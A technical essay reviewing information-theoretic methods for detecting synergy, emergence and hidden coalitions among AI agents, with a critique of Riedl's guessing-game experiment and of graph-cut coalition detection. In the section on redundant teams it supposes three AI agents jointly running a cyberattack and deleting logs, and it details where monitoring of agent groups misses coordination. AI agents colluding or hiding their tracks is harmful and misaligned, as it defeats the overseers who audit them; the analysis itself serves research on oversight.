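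The bootstrap instead estimates how uncertain the score is. Mijatovic and colleagues fit a linear model that predicts each moment from earlier ones, then use it to generate many new series with randomly redrawn errors. If the middle 95% of the new scores excludes zero, they count the original score as significant. This procedure keeps the dependence between the series, so it does not show what independent series would score. Resampling also does not remove bias. An independent triple in the Finnish data would score around −0.38, and its bootstrap interval could exclude zero.

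Comparing two systems raises another problem, because the share of synergy changes with the total amount of information. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a target equal to the average of two correlated sources plus noise. With little noise, the sources carry 2 bits about the target, and 56% of that is synergy under the minimum mutual information (MMI) measure. With a hundred times the noise variance, the total falls to 0.10 bits and the synergistic share to 26%. The system switches from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant even though the sources combine in the same way. Dividing synergy by the total information doesn't remove this effect.

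One solution is to generate many random systems, adjust the noise in each until its total information matches the real system's, and report where the real system's synergy ranks among the random systems' synergies. In brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin, raw synergy was lower than under placebo for each drug, but its rank was higher, meaning that there was more synergy than the reduced total information would suggest. Ranking also made two ways of measuring redundancy agree better. Across the three drugs, the correlations between their estimates of the change in synergy ranged from −0.44 to 0.22 before ranking and from 0.69 to 0.79 after.

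This method could compare a team of AI agents whose outputs are nearly predictable with a team whose outputs are much noisier. But the rank depends on which random systems the analyst generates, and Liardi and colleagues warn that these must resemble the real system in some meaningful way.

### Behaviour that changes during the record

All these estimates treat the rounds as samples from one fixed distribution. This assumption may fail when agents learn, when their context fills up or when a developer changes their instructions. Suppose three agents produce an even number of ones in every round of the first half of a log and an odd number in every round of the second half. Each half scores −1, but the whole log scores 0.

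Pooling can also create synergy. Suppose three independent agents receive four prompts in turn, and each prompt makes each agent favour one answer 90% of the time. If the favoured answers happen to match the four rows of the parity table, the agents score 0 under each prompt but −0.20 bits over the whole log. Time shifts would not detect this false positive, because they would also misalign the prompts.

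Mijatovic and colleagues mention regression with coefficients that change over time as one remedy. Splitting the log into periods is simpler, but using ten periods makes the bias in each about ten times larger. Many separate runs of the same task are better still, because an inspector can then combine agent A's record from one run with B's from another and C's from a third. These surrogates keep each agent's habits and any drift that depends on the round number, but remove interaction within a run.

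### Testing every triple

A team of 100 agents has 161,700 triples. If all the agents are independent and an inspector tests every triple for synergy at the 5% level, the inspector should expect 0.05 × 161,700 = 8,085 false alarms. Each agent would appear in about 243 of them on average. The results would look like many overlapping groups, even though no agent had responded to any other.

Persistent habits cause more false alarms if the surrogates don't preserve them. Suppose the agents are independent but repeat their last bit 90% of the time. The parity of three such agents also tends to persist, so 1,000 rounds provide only about as much evidence as 320 independent ones. Shuffling the rounds removes this persistence from the surrogates, so in a long record about 27% of the triples, or roughly 43,000, would pass falsely at the nominal 5% level.

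The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each triple must reach a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating p-values this small directly would take more than three million surrogates per triple. Another method needs far fewer surrogates. It builds perhaps 1,000 surrogate records of the whole team, notes the lowest score among all triples in each one, and accepts only triples in the original record that score below 95% of these minimums. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries among the reported groups, is less strict and suits a search that should find many real groups.

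Strong rules can be detected even with the strict correction. If three agents always produce an even number of ones between them and the rest toss fair coins, 23 rounds are enough to identify that triple among all 161,700 possible triples. If the number is even only 60% of the time, an inspector needs about 900 independent rounds for an 80% chance of finding the triple. Testing only 20 triples, chosen using message records, would reduce that to about 370 rounds.

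### What a log of AI agents would need

The table shows how many independent rounds would keep the plug-in bias below 0.01 bits for independent agents whose outputs are all equally likely.

| | Three agents | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed with two possible outputs each | 72 | 1,700 | 220,000 |
| Rounds needed with ten possible outputs each | 53,000 | 18 million | 5 trillion |

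Groups of three are testable if the log records each agent's output as one of two or three categories and covers several hundred to several thousand rounds, depending on how strong the effect is. Groups of five need a few thousand rounds of yes/no outputs, plus message records that narrow the search to a short list of candidate groups. For groups of ten, a general O-information test based on counting needs hundreds of thousands of rounds with the same ten agents. A Gaussian method would need far fewer rounds but would miss parity rules.

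Besides collecting enough rounds, the inspector should fix the output categories before computing any scores, because free text can be categorized in almost unlimited ways. The log should identify every agent in every round, include failed runs, and record shared prompts, hidden instructions and model changes. Separate runs are more useful than one long conversation, because successive rounds of a conversation are rarely independent.

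A log that is too short to estimate O-information may still be long enough to test a specific rule. For example, an inspector can test whether ten named agents always output an even number of ones by counting the rounds in which they do. If the agents were independent fair coins, the number of ones would be even in ten consecutive rounds about once in a thousand attempts. This probability applies only if the inspector chose the agents and the rule before looking at the log.

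## An experiment with groups of language models

Riedl applied the emergence tests to teams of ten language-model agents playing a guessing game. The study first appeared in October 2025 and was published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It reports synergy under all three prompts it compares and concludes that with one of them the teams "operate as an integrated, goal-directed unit". The data support the weaker conclusion that the prompt changes the statistical pattern in a team's guesses, but they don't show which agents, if any, form synergistic groups.

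### A game in which identical agents fail

The game, called group binary search, comes from research on human groups. In each round every agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the team wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise all the agents receive the same message, "too high" or "too low". They cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing.

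Riedl's project page gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents always guess the middle of the range that the feedback leaves open, they each guess 25, 12, 6, 3, 4 and then 5. Ten fives make 50, which is too low, and ten sixes make 60, which is too high, so the team can win only if its members guess differently, for example if five guess 5 and the other five guess 6.

Winning therefore requires different guesses but not coordination. If each agent tossed a coin to choose between 5 and 6, the team would hit 55 in about 25% of rounds and need about four rounds on average. Preliminary tests on 7,150 games are consistent with this. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. Each extra agent reduced the odds by about 8%.

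In the main experiment, 200 teams of GPT-4.1 agents (an OpenAI model from 2025) played in each of three conditions.

- **Plain:** The prompt explains the game and recommends binary search.
- **Persona:** Each agent also receives a description of a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. Every team draws ten characters from the same list of 20.
- **Theory of mind:** Agents have personas and a further instruction to think step by step about what others might guess, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

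The third prompt directly requests the complementary behaviour that the study then looks for. It is also the only prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of thinking about others from the effect of thinking more carefully.

### From guesses to scores

The analysis replaces each guess with its deviation from an equal share of the target. With a target of 55, an equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 6 has a deviation of +0.5. The macro signal is the group error, the sum of the ten deviations. Riedl then sorts each variable's values into low and high and relates each round to the next.

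Two of the scores are the practical criterion and emergence capacity. The other two concern triples. $I_3$ is the information that three agents' current guesses carry about the next group error:

$$I_3 = I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t};\,V_{t+1}).$$

$G_3$ is the amount by which the triple outperforms its most informative pair:

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max\{I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t};V_{t+1}),\; I(X_{i,t},X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),\; I(X_{j,t},X_{k,t};V_{t+1})\}.$$

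For both, the team's score is the median over its 120 triples.

Neither triple score measures synergy alone. Three agents that always make the same choice could predict the next error perfectly, which would give an $I_3$ of 1 bit with no synergy. $G_3$ would then be zero, but it also rises when each agent contributes information the others lack. Suppose ten independent agents each hold a random bit that they almost never change, and the macro signal is the sum of the bits. $G_3$ is then about 0.10 bits, because knowing a third agent's bit narrows down the sum a little further. $G_3$ also cannot be negative when calculated from exact probabilities, since three agents always carry at least as much information as any two of them. A positive $G_3$ is therefore meaningful only in comparison with surrogate data.

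Riedl's main test of emergence capacity uses the redundancy function I_min. Riedl repeats the test with minimum mutual information (MMI) and uses the Jeffreys and Miller–Madow corrections to reduce estimation bias. The two tests are less independent than they appear, because both redundancy functions assign synergy to the two-bit copy.

### Results for GPT-4.1

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The emergence scores did, but not in the order the study's conclusion would suggest. In the table, a "corrected" score is the observed score minus the median score of the shuffled data, calculated after a straight-line time trend was removed from each agent's guesses.

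| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion: p-value for corrected scores above zero | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Emergence capacity: teams with p below 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same, using MMI | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Emergence capacity with three categories: p-value for corrected scores above zero | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |

The evidence for synergy was weakest in the theory-of-mind condition. With two categories, its corrected emergence capacity was not significantly above zero at the 5% level (p = 0.099), and with three categories there was no sign of an effect. Riedl nevertheless says on his project page that this condition has "strong, sustained emergence capacity".

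The main evidence for the theory-of-mind prompt is that $I_3$ was significantly higher with it than in the plain or persona condition. Riedl and Rosas later divided the same information by the entropy of the group error and called the result Total Stability. It was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly higher in the theory-of-mind condition. They interpret this as a team settling into a stable collective pattern. That may be right, but $I_3$ would also rise if all the agents responded to the feedback in the same way. $G_3$, which removes what the best pair already provides, was lower in the theory-of-mind condition than in the plain one (p = 0.036) and no different from the persona condition.

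A separate test checked whether agents differed consistently in how high they guessed or in how their guesses changed over time. Such differences were more common with personas and most common with the theory-of-mind prompt. The agents' written reasoning sometimes refers to teammates, as in "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". Neither the presence of particular personas in a team nor the diversity of the team's personas predicted success or synergy.

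Riedl also tested whether synergy helps teams succeed. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014). Each one-unit increase in redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by about 1.27, and vice versa. Riedl's explanation is that a team needs both a common goal and different contributions.

The regression cannot establish this, because the experiment randomized the prompts, not the amounts of synergy and redundancy. A team already closing in on the target may become more predictable in both ways before it wins. In a further analysis, the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by an estimated 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the confidence interval just includes zero (p = 0.053).

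### Few significant teams and a tiny combined p-value

On the practical criterion, only 21 of 600 teams (about 3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 30 expected by chance. Yet Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of all the teams, gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

These figures are compatible because Fisher's method adds up $-2\ln p$ over all the teams, so its result depends on every p-value, not just those below 0.05. Suppose 3.5% of the p-values were below 0.05 and the rest were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.6. No more teams than expected by chance would be significant, but the combined p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶ because there would be no values between 0.6 and 1.

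One possible reason is that many teams have a weak effect but play too few rounds for it to be detected. Short games also limit how small a p-value can be. Riedl's appendix describes shuffling blocks of two rounds, and the three blocks in a six-round game can be arranged in only six orders. Even if the real order scores highest of the six, an exact test cannot give a p-value below about 0.17.

The other possibility is that the shuffled games differ from the real ones in some way unrelated to synergy. If shuffling slightly lowers the score of every team, including teams whose members ignore one another, the p-values will all be a little too small. With 600 teams, Fisher's method would combine these small errors into an extremely small p-value. The combined result therefore shows that the games differ from their shuffled versions, but not why they differ or how many teams are affected.

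Results for a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that this concern is real. About 3.3% of its teams were individually significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1.000. If the surrogates matched the real games in everything except synergy, a combined value so close to 1 would be as surprising as one close to 0. The real games systematically scored below the shuffled ones, probably because these agents swung between too high and too low together, and the practical criterion subtracts such redundancy many times.

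Most of a corrected score can also come from the correction itself. For GPT-4.1, the median practical score was 0.19 before the time trend was removed and 0.07 afterward, but the highest was 4.88. With two categories, the group error can carry at most 1 bit of information about its next value, so the score before correction cannot exceed 1. At least 3.88 of the highest score must therefore come from subtracting a strongly negative surrogate score. Riedl and Rosas warn against a different misreading. They say that a practical score that is positive only because the individual agents predict almost nothing reflects the macro signal, not synergy.

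Across the three conditions, 32% of teams were individually significant for emergence capacity, far more than 5%, so this measure does not have the problem of too few significant teams. The main question for it is whether the surrogates preserve the agents' habits.

### Whether the surrogates keep the agents' habits

Riedl's main text describes separate time shifts, but the appendix describes a joint shuffle of two-round blocks for the main correction. A third method swaps guesses among agents within each round, which keeps the team's total but breaks the link between each agent and its own past.

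The table compares their effects on two kinds of agents that never adapt to one another. Agents of the first kind almost always repeat their last choice. Agents of the second kind follow a shared signal that alternates between high and low, and each independently has a 10% chance of error, much like a team that keeps switching between guesses of 5 and 6. The values are emergence capacity under MMI, in bits, for long records of ten-agent teams.

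| | Independent agents that repeat themselves | Agents that follow a shared alternating signal |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Two-round blocks, all agents together | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Guesses swapped within each round | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Separate time shifts | 1.00 | 0.15 |

A surrogate prevents a false alarm if its score matches the real one. All three methods achieve this match for the alternating signal. The block shuffle does so because every block contains one high round followed by one low round, so reordering the blocks preserves the alternation. For agents that repeat themselves, only separate time shifts prevent a false alarm.

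How much this matters depends on how persistent the agents are. They don't have to repeat an exact number. With two categories, an agent that moves from 12 to 11 to 10 may count as "high" throughout. Removing a straight-line trend does not solve the problem, since binary search does not follow a straight line. In the example with a target of 55, the guesses 25, 12, 6, 3, 4 and 5 are above their best-fitting line in the first round, below it for the next three and above it for the last two, so the categories still tend to persist.

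Riedl tried to correct for this by subtracting the behaviour of a simulated agent that follows binary search exactly. The practical scores remained positive, with a median of 0.11. The subtraction is a useful check against the shared search path, but it does not account for the habits of individual agents because every simulated agent behaves identically.

Separate time shifts would still leave one ambiguity, because they break both the agents' shared response to the feedback and any adaptation to teammates. A replay experiment could distinguish the two by giving ten agents the feedback recorded in an earlier game, so that no agent's guesses affected what the others were told. If the synergy remained, mutual adaptation could not be its cause.

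### Games that stop at success

A game ends as soon as the team hits the target, so better teams have shorter records. About 23% of the games ended before round ten. As Riedl notes, unsuccessful teams have more time to develop complex patterns, which can make synergy look like a cause of failure.

Estimates from short records are also less reliable. With two categories, emergence capacity requires a table of 16 cells, one for each pairing of the pair's four possible current states with its four possible next states. A ten-round game provides only nine transitions to fill that table. The Jeffreys correction adds eight imaginary observations, so the estimate depends on them almost as much as on the game.

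Stopping at success also selects the data according to a common effect. In the last round of a successful game, the ten deviations always add up to zero, so any nine of them determine the tenth. In every earlier round, the sum is not zero. The last round has little influence on a long record, but in a ten-round game it accounts for one of the nine steps.

To make games comparable, Riedl repeated the practical test on records cut to a fixed length. With 15 rounds, the combined result was significant overall, in the plain condition and in the theory-of-mind condition, but not quite in the persona condition (p = 0.059). With ten rounds, only the theory-of-mind condition remained significant (p = 0.028), even though the plain condition had the strongest evidence in the full records. Shorter records make real effects harder to detect, so this does not refute the main result.

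The analysis of success used the first ten rounds for the same reason. Some games had ended too early to include, so the analysis gave extra weight to included games with similarly difficult targets. This weighting could not correct for other differences between fast and slow teams.

### Which agents would form the group

The study reports a median over all pairs or triples of agents in a team. The median indicates whether synergy is widespread, but the study does not identify which agents form a synergistic group.

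If a team contains two overlapping groups, {A, B, C} and {C, D, E}, and every other triple scores zero, then only two of the 120 triples have a positive score and the median is zero. Much larger groups could also go unnoticed. If all 56 triples within a set of eight agents had positive scores and the others scored zero, the median would still be zero. The median over pairs has the same weakness.

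A positive median also doesn't show which models form a group. It could come from one large group, several overlapping ones, or a weak tendency shared by most of the team.

Riedl's aim in localizing synergy is to tell whether it depends on stable differences between agents or on how their behaviour lines up over time. Riedl and Rosas summarize the evidence as locating synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets". This fits poorly with the original paper, which reports significant synergy in triples that no pair can explain. About 20% of teams had a significant $G_3$.

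The data might still allow a search for specific groups. A single game is too short to score a triple reliably, but any three of the 20 characters should appear together in about 21 of the 200 teams in each persona condition. An analyst could combine those games and test whether the same three characters repeatedly complement one another. The search would cover 1,140 triples, so it would need a correction for multiple tests.

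### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, and the results were mixed. If a cell has three values, they are for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind conditions, in that order.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 11, 14, 5.5 | 53, 59, 61 | 60, 75, 71 | 51, 71, 58 |
| Practical criterion, combined p | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.662 | 0.0002 |
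| Emergence capacity, p for corrected scores | 0.25, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.11, 0.01, 0.20 | 0.006, 0.19, 0.003 | all below 10⁻⁹ |
| $I_3$, combined p | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 1.000 |
| $G_3$, combined p | 1.000 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Plain teams whose agents differed consistently | 86% | 68% | 64% | 89% |

The effect of the third prompt varied by model. It gave Llama 70B its highest success rate and Llama 8B its lowest, while Gemini and Qwen did best with personas alone.

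The Llama 8B teams show why a high $I_3$ is hard to interpret. They rarely won, yet 15.8% of them had a significant $I_3$, compared with 2% of GPT-4.1 teams. Riedl attributes this to oscillation, since agents that swing back and forth together make the next error easy to predict. But for GPT-4.1, the study interprets a higher $I_3$ as alignment with the goal. Other evidence may justify interpreting the score differently for the two models, but the score alone cannot.

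Consistent differences between agents don't indicate success either. They appeared in 86% of the plain Llama 8B teams, whose agents all had the same instructions. Each agent can see its own earlier guesses, so a random difference in the first few rounds may persist.

The Qwen result has a more specific explanation. Qwen3's agents often got stuck in their reasoning when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They kept reconsidering what the others might be doing and failed to settle on an answer, which Riedl calls "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". To get them to finish, he added an instruction to repeat the last guess after re-evaluating more than once. Qwen then had by far the strongest evidence of emergence capacity in all three conditions, as one would expect if the test wrongly counted repetition as synergy. However, Riedl did not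 run Qwen without the added instruction for comparison.

### Stated limits and the later defence

Riedl acknowledges several of these difficulties. The experiment covers one task, entropy is hard to estimate from short records, and tests on pairs will miss synergy among larger groups. Synergy, redundancy and performance also develop together, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Riedl adds that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and that very simple systems can produce it.

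Riedl and Rosas defend the general approach by arguing that simpler measures mix different kinds of information. They accept that any claim depends on the choice of parts, target, time lag and redundancy function, and point out that the experiment used three targets and two redundancy functions. They also count the random assignment of prompts as causal evidence. It is evidence that changing the prompt changed the scores, but it doesn't show that the agents influenced one another, because a prompt could also change each agent's individual habits.

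They did not fully follow their own reporting guidelines in this experiment. One guideline is to use a second redundancy function from a different family, which could give a different result from the first. Another is to check the software on an example where MMI and BROJA give different results. BROJA would be practical here because emergence capacity uses only two sources at a time. BROJA also assigns no synergy to independent agents that repeat themselves. Reanalyzing the published games with BROJA and separate time shifts would test the main finding without running new games.

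### Later studies of AI groups

Later work has mostly used other methods to examine similar questions. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and language models in the same game, in groups of 2 to 17. It measured behaviour directly and did not calculate synergy. When the feedback included the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while the models tended to overshoot, correcting about 139% on average.

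In large groups with numerical feedback, 19% of human players also simplified the problem for the others by keeping the same guess throughout a game, so fewer people were adjusting. No model did this in any condition, and mixing different models in one group did not reduce the constant switching. This weakens the idea that language models naturally develop the stable roles seen in people, although Maini and colleagues did not use personas and tested models other than GPT-4.1. With only "too high" or "too low" as feedback, however, medium-sized groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step did better than humans, needing 7.6 rounds on average compared with 10.8.

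Information decomposition has been used more outside teams of AI agents. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning agents and relates causal emergence to their final reward, but it studies how well the parts of an individual agent work together. Riedl and Rosas also describe a study of people working with an AI assistant. Users improved on questions that the assistant could not solve alone, which Riedl and Rosas interpret as synergy between user and assistant. Their definition also includes cases where the assistant merely prompts someone to recall an answer they already knew.

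*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) avoids many of the problems with observed scores by running an experiment. It keeps the number of contacts between every pair of language-model agents fixed and changes only how those contacts are arranged into meetings. For example, three agents could meet once as a trio or hold three separate conversations in pairs. Each pair is in contact once either way, so if the agents behave differently, the number of pairwise contacts cannot explain the difference. The same design could test whether scores on Riedl's measures rise when an experimenter creates a real group and fall when the same agents meet only in pairs.

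## Whether a synergistic group is a unit that acts

Suppose an inspector has a long record, uses surrogates that keep each agent's habits, and still finds that three AI agents are synergistic. It is tempting to conclude that the three have become a single agent. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The three agents carry synergistic information.
2. The group as a whole therefore has something that its members lack.
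3. A whole that has something its members lack is a unit in its own right.
4. So the three agents are a unit that acts.

Even if the measurement is sound, it is unclear what it means for a group to "have" information. In the parity trio, an observer who reads any two outputs can work out the third, so the information is available to the observer. It doesn't follow that any agent, or anything else in the system, ever reads the outputs together.

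It also doesn't follow that a group with something extra is a unit. Three stones can together weigh exactly ten kilograms when none does alone, but we wouldn't call the pile a unit for that reason. The conclusion that the group acts would need a premise about action, and the argument has none.

A more modest claim is that synergy is evidence, rather than proof, that a group acts as a unit. This is true only if synergy is more common in groups that act as units than in groups that don't.

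### What a unit would need

Researchers who try to define agents usually require much more than synergy. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) list individuality, perception, action and goal-directedness in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*. Individuality comes first because there has to be something that acts. The goals should also be the agent's own, such as staying in existence, rather than its programmer's.

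In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) define action and perception for whatever set of entities a researcher has already chosen, and they treat that choice as largely independent of the definitions. So a researcher could settle which groups of agents count as entities and still not know which of them act.

For a group of AI agents, "unit" could mean any of the following:

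- **Persistence:** the group outlasts a single exchange, perhaps even the replacement of a member.
- **Self-prediction:** the group's present state helps to predict its future state.
- **A boundary:** there is a principled way to say which agents are inside and which belong to the environment.
- **Shared goals:** assuming a common goal helps to predict what the members will do in new situations.
- **Joint response:** if someone blocks or changes one member, the others adjust.

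O-information calculated from single rounds tests none of these. The time-lagged measures test self-prediction.

### Strangers who share a secret

Suppose a registry keeps a one-bit secret and divides it among three strangers every day. It sends random bits to two of them and chooses the third person's bit so that the parity of all three equals the secret. Any one or two of the strangers know nothing about the secret, but all three together could recover it exactly. With the secret as the target, the strangers have 1 bit of synergy, the most possible for a one-bit target. Cryptographers design such schemes so that only the full group has the information.

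If the secret changes on one day in ten, the strangers, like the earlier group whose parity usually persists, have a causally emergent macro signal, with a practical score of +0.53 bits. This holds even if they live in different countries and never hear of one another.

If the people holding the bits met and pooled them to open a safe, they would be acting together, but their synergy about the secret would be the same as before they met. So synergy is not enough to make a group a unit that acts, even when the synergy persists over time.

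### Teams that look redundant

Synergy is also not necessary for a group to act as a unit. Suppose three AI agents carry out a cyberattack on a fixed schedule. One writes the code, one uploads it and one deletes the logs. The stage of the schedule determines what all three are doing, so anyone who sees one agent's action can infer the other two. The record of their actions is therefore redundant, even though the agents divide the work and pursue one plan.

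Riedl and Rosas distinguish "integration-as-oneness", which they associate with redundancy, from integration as cooperation, which they associate with synergy. On that reading, we might expect a group that had become one thing to show redundancy.

Agreement can also remove the synergy that a rule would otherwise produce. In the earlier approval example, two independent votes have at least 0.19 bits of synergy about whether the software goes live. If the agents confer first and always vote the same way, either vote alone reveals the outcome and the synergy falls to zero, even though the rule is the same and the agents are coordinating more.

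### How far emergence is from being a unit

In October 2026 Riedl and Rosas argued explicitly for using synergy as the test of emergence. They object that researchers call a result emergent whenever a system does better than its components, without a shared definition for comparing or disputing such claims. They contrast their criterion, synergy about task outcomes, with the "emergent abilities" that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models, which can be artefacts of how a test is scored.

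Riedl and Rosas respond to critics who think O-information would work just as well. They call it a useful summary, but say researchers still need to distinguish redundancy from synergy to state what they are claiming. Others might prefer hypergraphs or tests of whether an interaction can be reduced to pairs. Riedl and Rosas answer that these tools describe the structure of an interaction without identifying the type of information it carries about a target. They accept that language models, teams of agents and people working with AI have very different mechanisms, and say experiments will show whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

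These replies are reasonable defenses of a vocabulary for saying that a whole exceeds its parts, but they do not address whether the whole is an agent. Riedl and Rosas also set out an "evidence ladder" for claims about synergy, with five steps: detecting it, localizing it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. A research team could complete all five without asking whether a group has goals.

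The earlier example of people working with an AI assistant shows the gap. Riedl and Rosas argue by elimination:

1. The information that the person and the assistant carry about a correct answer must be unique to the person, unique to the assistant, redundant or synergistic.
2. On questions the assistant can't solve alone, it carries almost no information by itself. That leaves little room for redundancy or for information unique to the assistant.
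3. People still do better on these questions with the assistant than without it. Their ability to work with it is also statistically distinct from their ability to work alone, so the improvement is not just their own knowledge.
4. What remains must be synergy.

The second step is open to question, because an assistant can give a wrong final answer and still supply a useful fact. Riedl and Rosas say that only the human adapts in this partnership, by learning when to delegate, when to ask again and when to distrust the answer. If the argument succeeds, the pair would count as emergent even though the human does all the coordinating, as someone does with a good reference book.

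Their general definition makes synergy necessary for emergence, but in the human–AI example they treat positive synergy as sufficient to meet the criterion. This is harmless as a definition of emergence, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes "emergent" to mean "a new agent", as in the earlier conclusion that teams playing a guessing game operate as a goal-directed unit.

### Coalitions found by cutting a graph

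Another way to look for units is to examine the agents' internal states. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, define a coalition as a set of agents whose internal states depend more on one another than on the rest of the system. They estimate the mutual information between the internal states of each pair of agents, use these estimates as link strengths in a graph, and then look for the best place to cut the graph in two.

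A good cut breaks little mutual information but doesn't just detach one weakly connected agent. For two sides $P$ and $Q$, the method approximately minimizes

$$\text{Ncut}(P,Q)=\frac{\text{cut}(P,Q)}{\text{vol}(P)}+\frac{\text{cut}(P,Q)}{\text{vol}(Q)},$$

where the cut is the total strength of the links between the sides and a side's volume is the sum of its members' link strengths. Checking every possible division would take too long, so the software calculates a number for each agent, called its coordinate in the Fiedler vector. Agents with negative numbers go on one side and the rest go on the other. Cutting each side again reveals smaller coalitions inside larger ones.

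The main test used twelve small neural networks as agents, in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Every round, each group and each pair had a shared target, which its members received as input. Agents earned more when their group chose the same action, with a bonus when their partner did. After 20,000 rounds of training, the first cut separated one whole group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the other. Further cuts found all six pairs in every run.

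In another experiment, two agents swapped groups after 10,000 rounds. The average reward dipped and then recovered, so it gave no lasting sign of the swap. The cuts found the new groups in all five runs.

Berg and colleagues also ran a control in which twelve agents each learned separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, and clustering the agents by behaviour recovered the three groups perfectly. The mutual information between their internal states showed no groups when each agent received its own random input, but it did show the groups when all the agents received the same input.

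This control is well designed, but it raises doubt about the main result. In the main test, only members of the same group received the same target. Networks that process the same input will usually have related internal states, whether or not they have learned to work together. The swap has the same problem if the agents began receiving their new groups' targets, as the rules of the game imply. Measuring untrained networks on the same inputs would show how much of the pattern comes from shared input alone.

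Berg and colleagues then applied the method to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, treating four names in a prompt as the agents. When the prompt described two teams, the cut separated them in all five runs. When the stated teams conflicted with the described interactions, the cut followed the stated teams. A clear division can therefore reflect a story about teams even when no agents are acting. The researchers caution that the result does not show several agents inside one model.

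The method cannot return overlapping groups, because each cut puts every agent on exactly one side. Repeating the cuts produces only nested groups. Suppose {A, B, C} and {C, D, E} are coalitions with equally strong links inside them and no links between A or B and D or E. A and B get coordinates of one sign, D and E get coordinates of the opposite sign, and C gets zero. The published rule places zeros on the positive side, but which side is positive is arbitrary, so C's coalition would depend on how the software happened to set the signs.

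In the earlier five-agent example, where parity rules connect the same two trios, the method has nothing to cut because no pair shares mutual information. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss this kind of synergy. They recommend it for screening, followed by causal or behavioural tests.

### Individuals that predict their own future

Biologists have a similar problem in deciding what counts as an individual. An ant colony behaves like one in some respects, though it consists of many separate animals. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that individuals are groups that carry information from their past into their future. They divide the world into a system $S$ and its environment $E$ and define three scores:

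$$A^*=I(S_{t+1};S_t),\qquad A=I(S_{t+1};S_t|E_t),\qquad nC=I(S_{t+1};E_t|S_t).$$

- **Organismal individuality ($A^*$)** is how well the system's present predicts its future. It consists of information unique to the system plus information it shares redundantly with the environment.
- **Colonial individuality ($A$)** is what the system adds for someone who already knows the environment. It combines the system's unique information with synergy between system and environment.
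- **Environmental determination ($nC$)** is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. It combines the environment's unique information with the same synergy.

The synergy in these scores is between the group and its surroundings. Synergy among the members has no special role, and a group of identical agents can score well.

The strangers with the secret pass the organismal test. Their bits provide 0.53 bits of information about the next day's bits, so $A^*$ is 0.53. If the environment is the registry's current secret, $nC$ is zero, because the strangers' bits already reveal the secret. Krakauer and colleagues call such a system informationally closed, and note that closure does not require causal independence. The colonial score is also zero, because once the secret is known, the strangers' bits add no information about the next day's. The organismal and colonial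 scores differ because the same regularity is counted as the strangers' in the first and as the environment's in the second.

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to ecology in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*. They simulated species that evolve together and measured how well groups of different sizes predicted their own future populations, adjusting the scores for group size. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where stable populations break down, single species scored highest. The simulation had no explicit group-level interactions, so groups can become better self-predictors than their members without them.

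The theory allows an agent to belong to two individuals. A researcher can test {A, B, C} with D and E as its environment, then test {C, D, E} with A and B as its environment. Krakauer and colleagues expect individuality to come in degrees and individuals to contain other individuals.

The organismal and colonial scores can never fall when the system grows, which makes it hard to decide where one individual stops. In the 2014 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues suggested expanding the boundary until further additions no longer improve prediction. In the 2020 version, they acknowledge that the scores alone do not give precise boundaries and that a researcher would have to add a penalty for size.

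Overlap makes this harder. Suppose the parity of A, B and C stays the same in nine rounds out of ten, the parity of C, D and E independently does the same, and everything else is random. The organismal scores, in bits, are as follows.

| Set | Score | Score per member |
|---|---|---|
| ABC or CDE | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| ABC and one outsider | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| ABDE | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| ABCDE | 1.06 | 0.21 |

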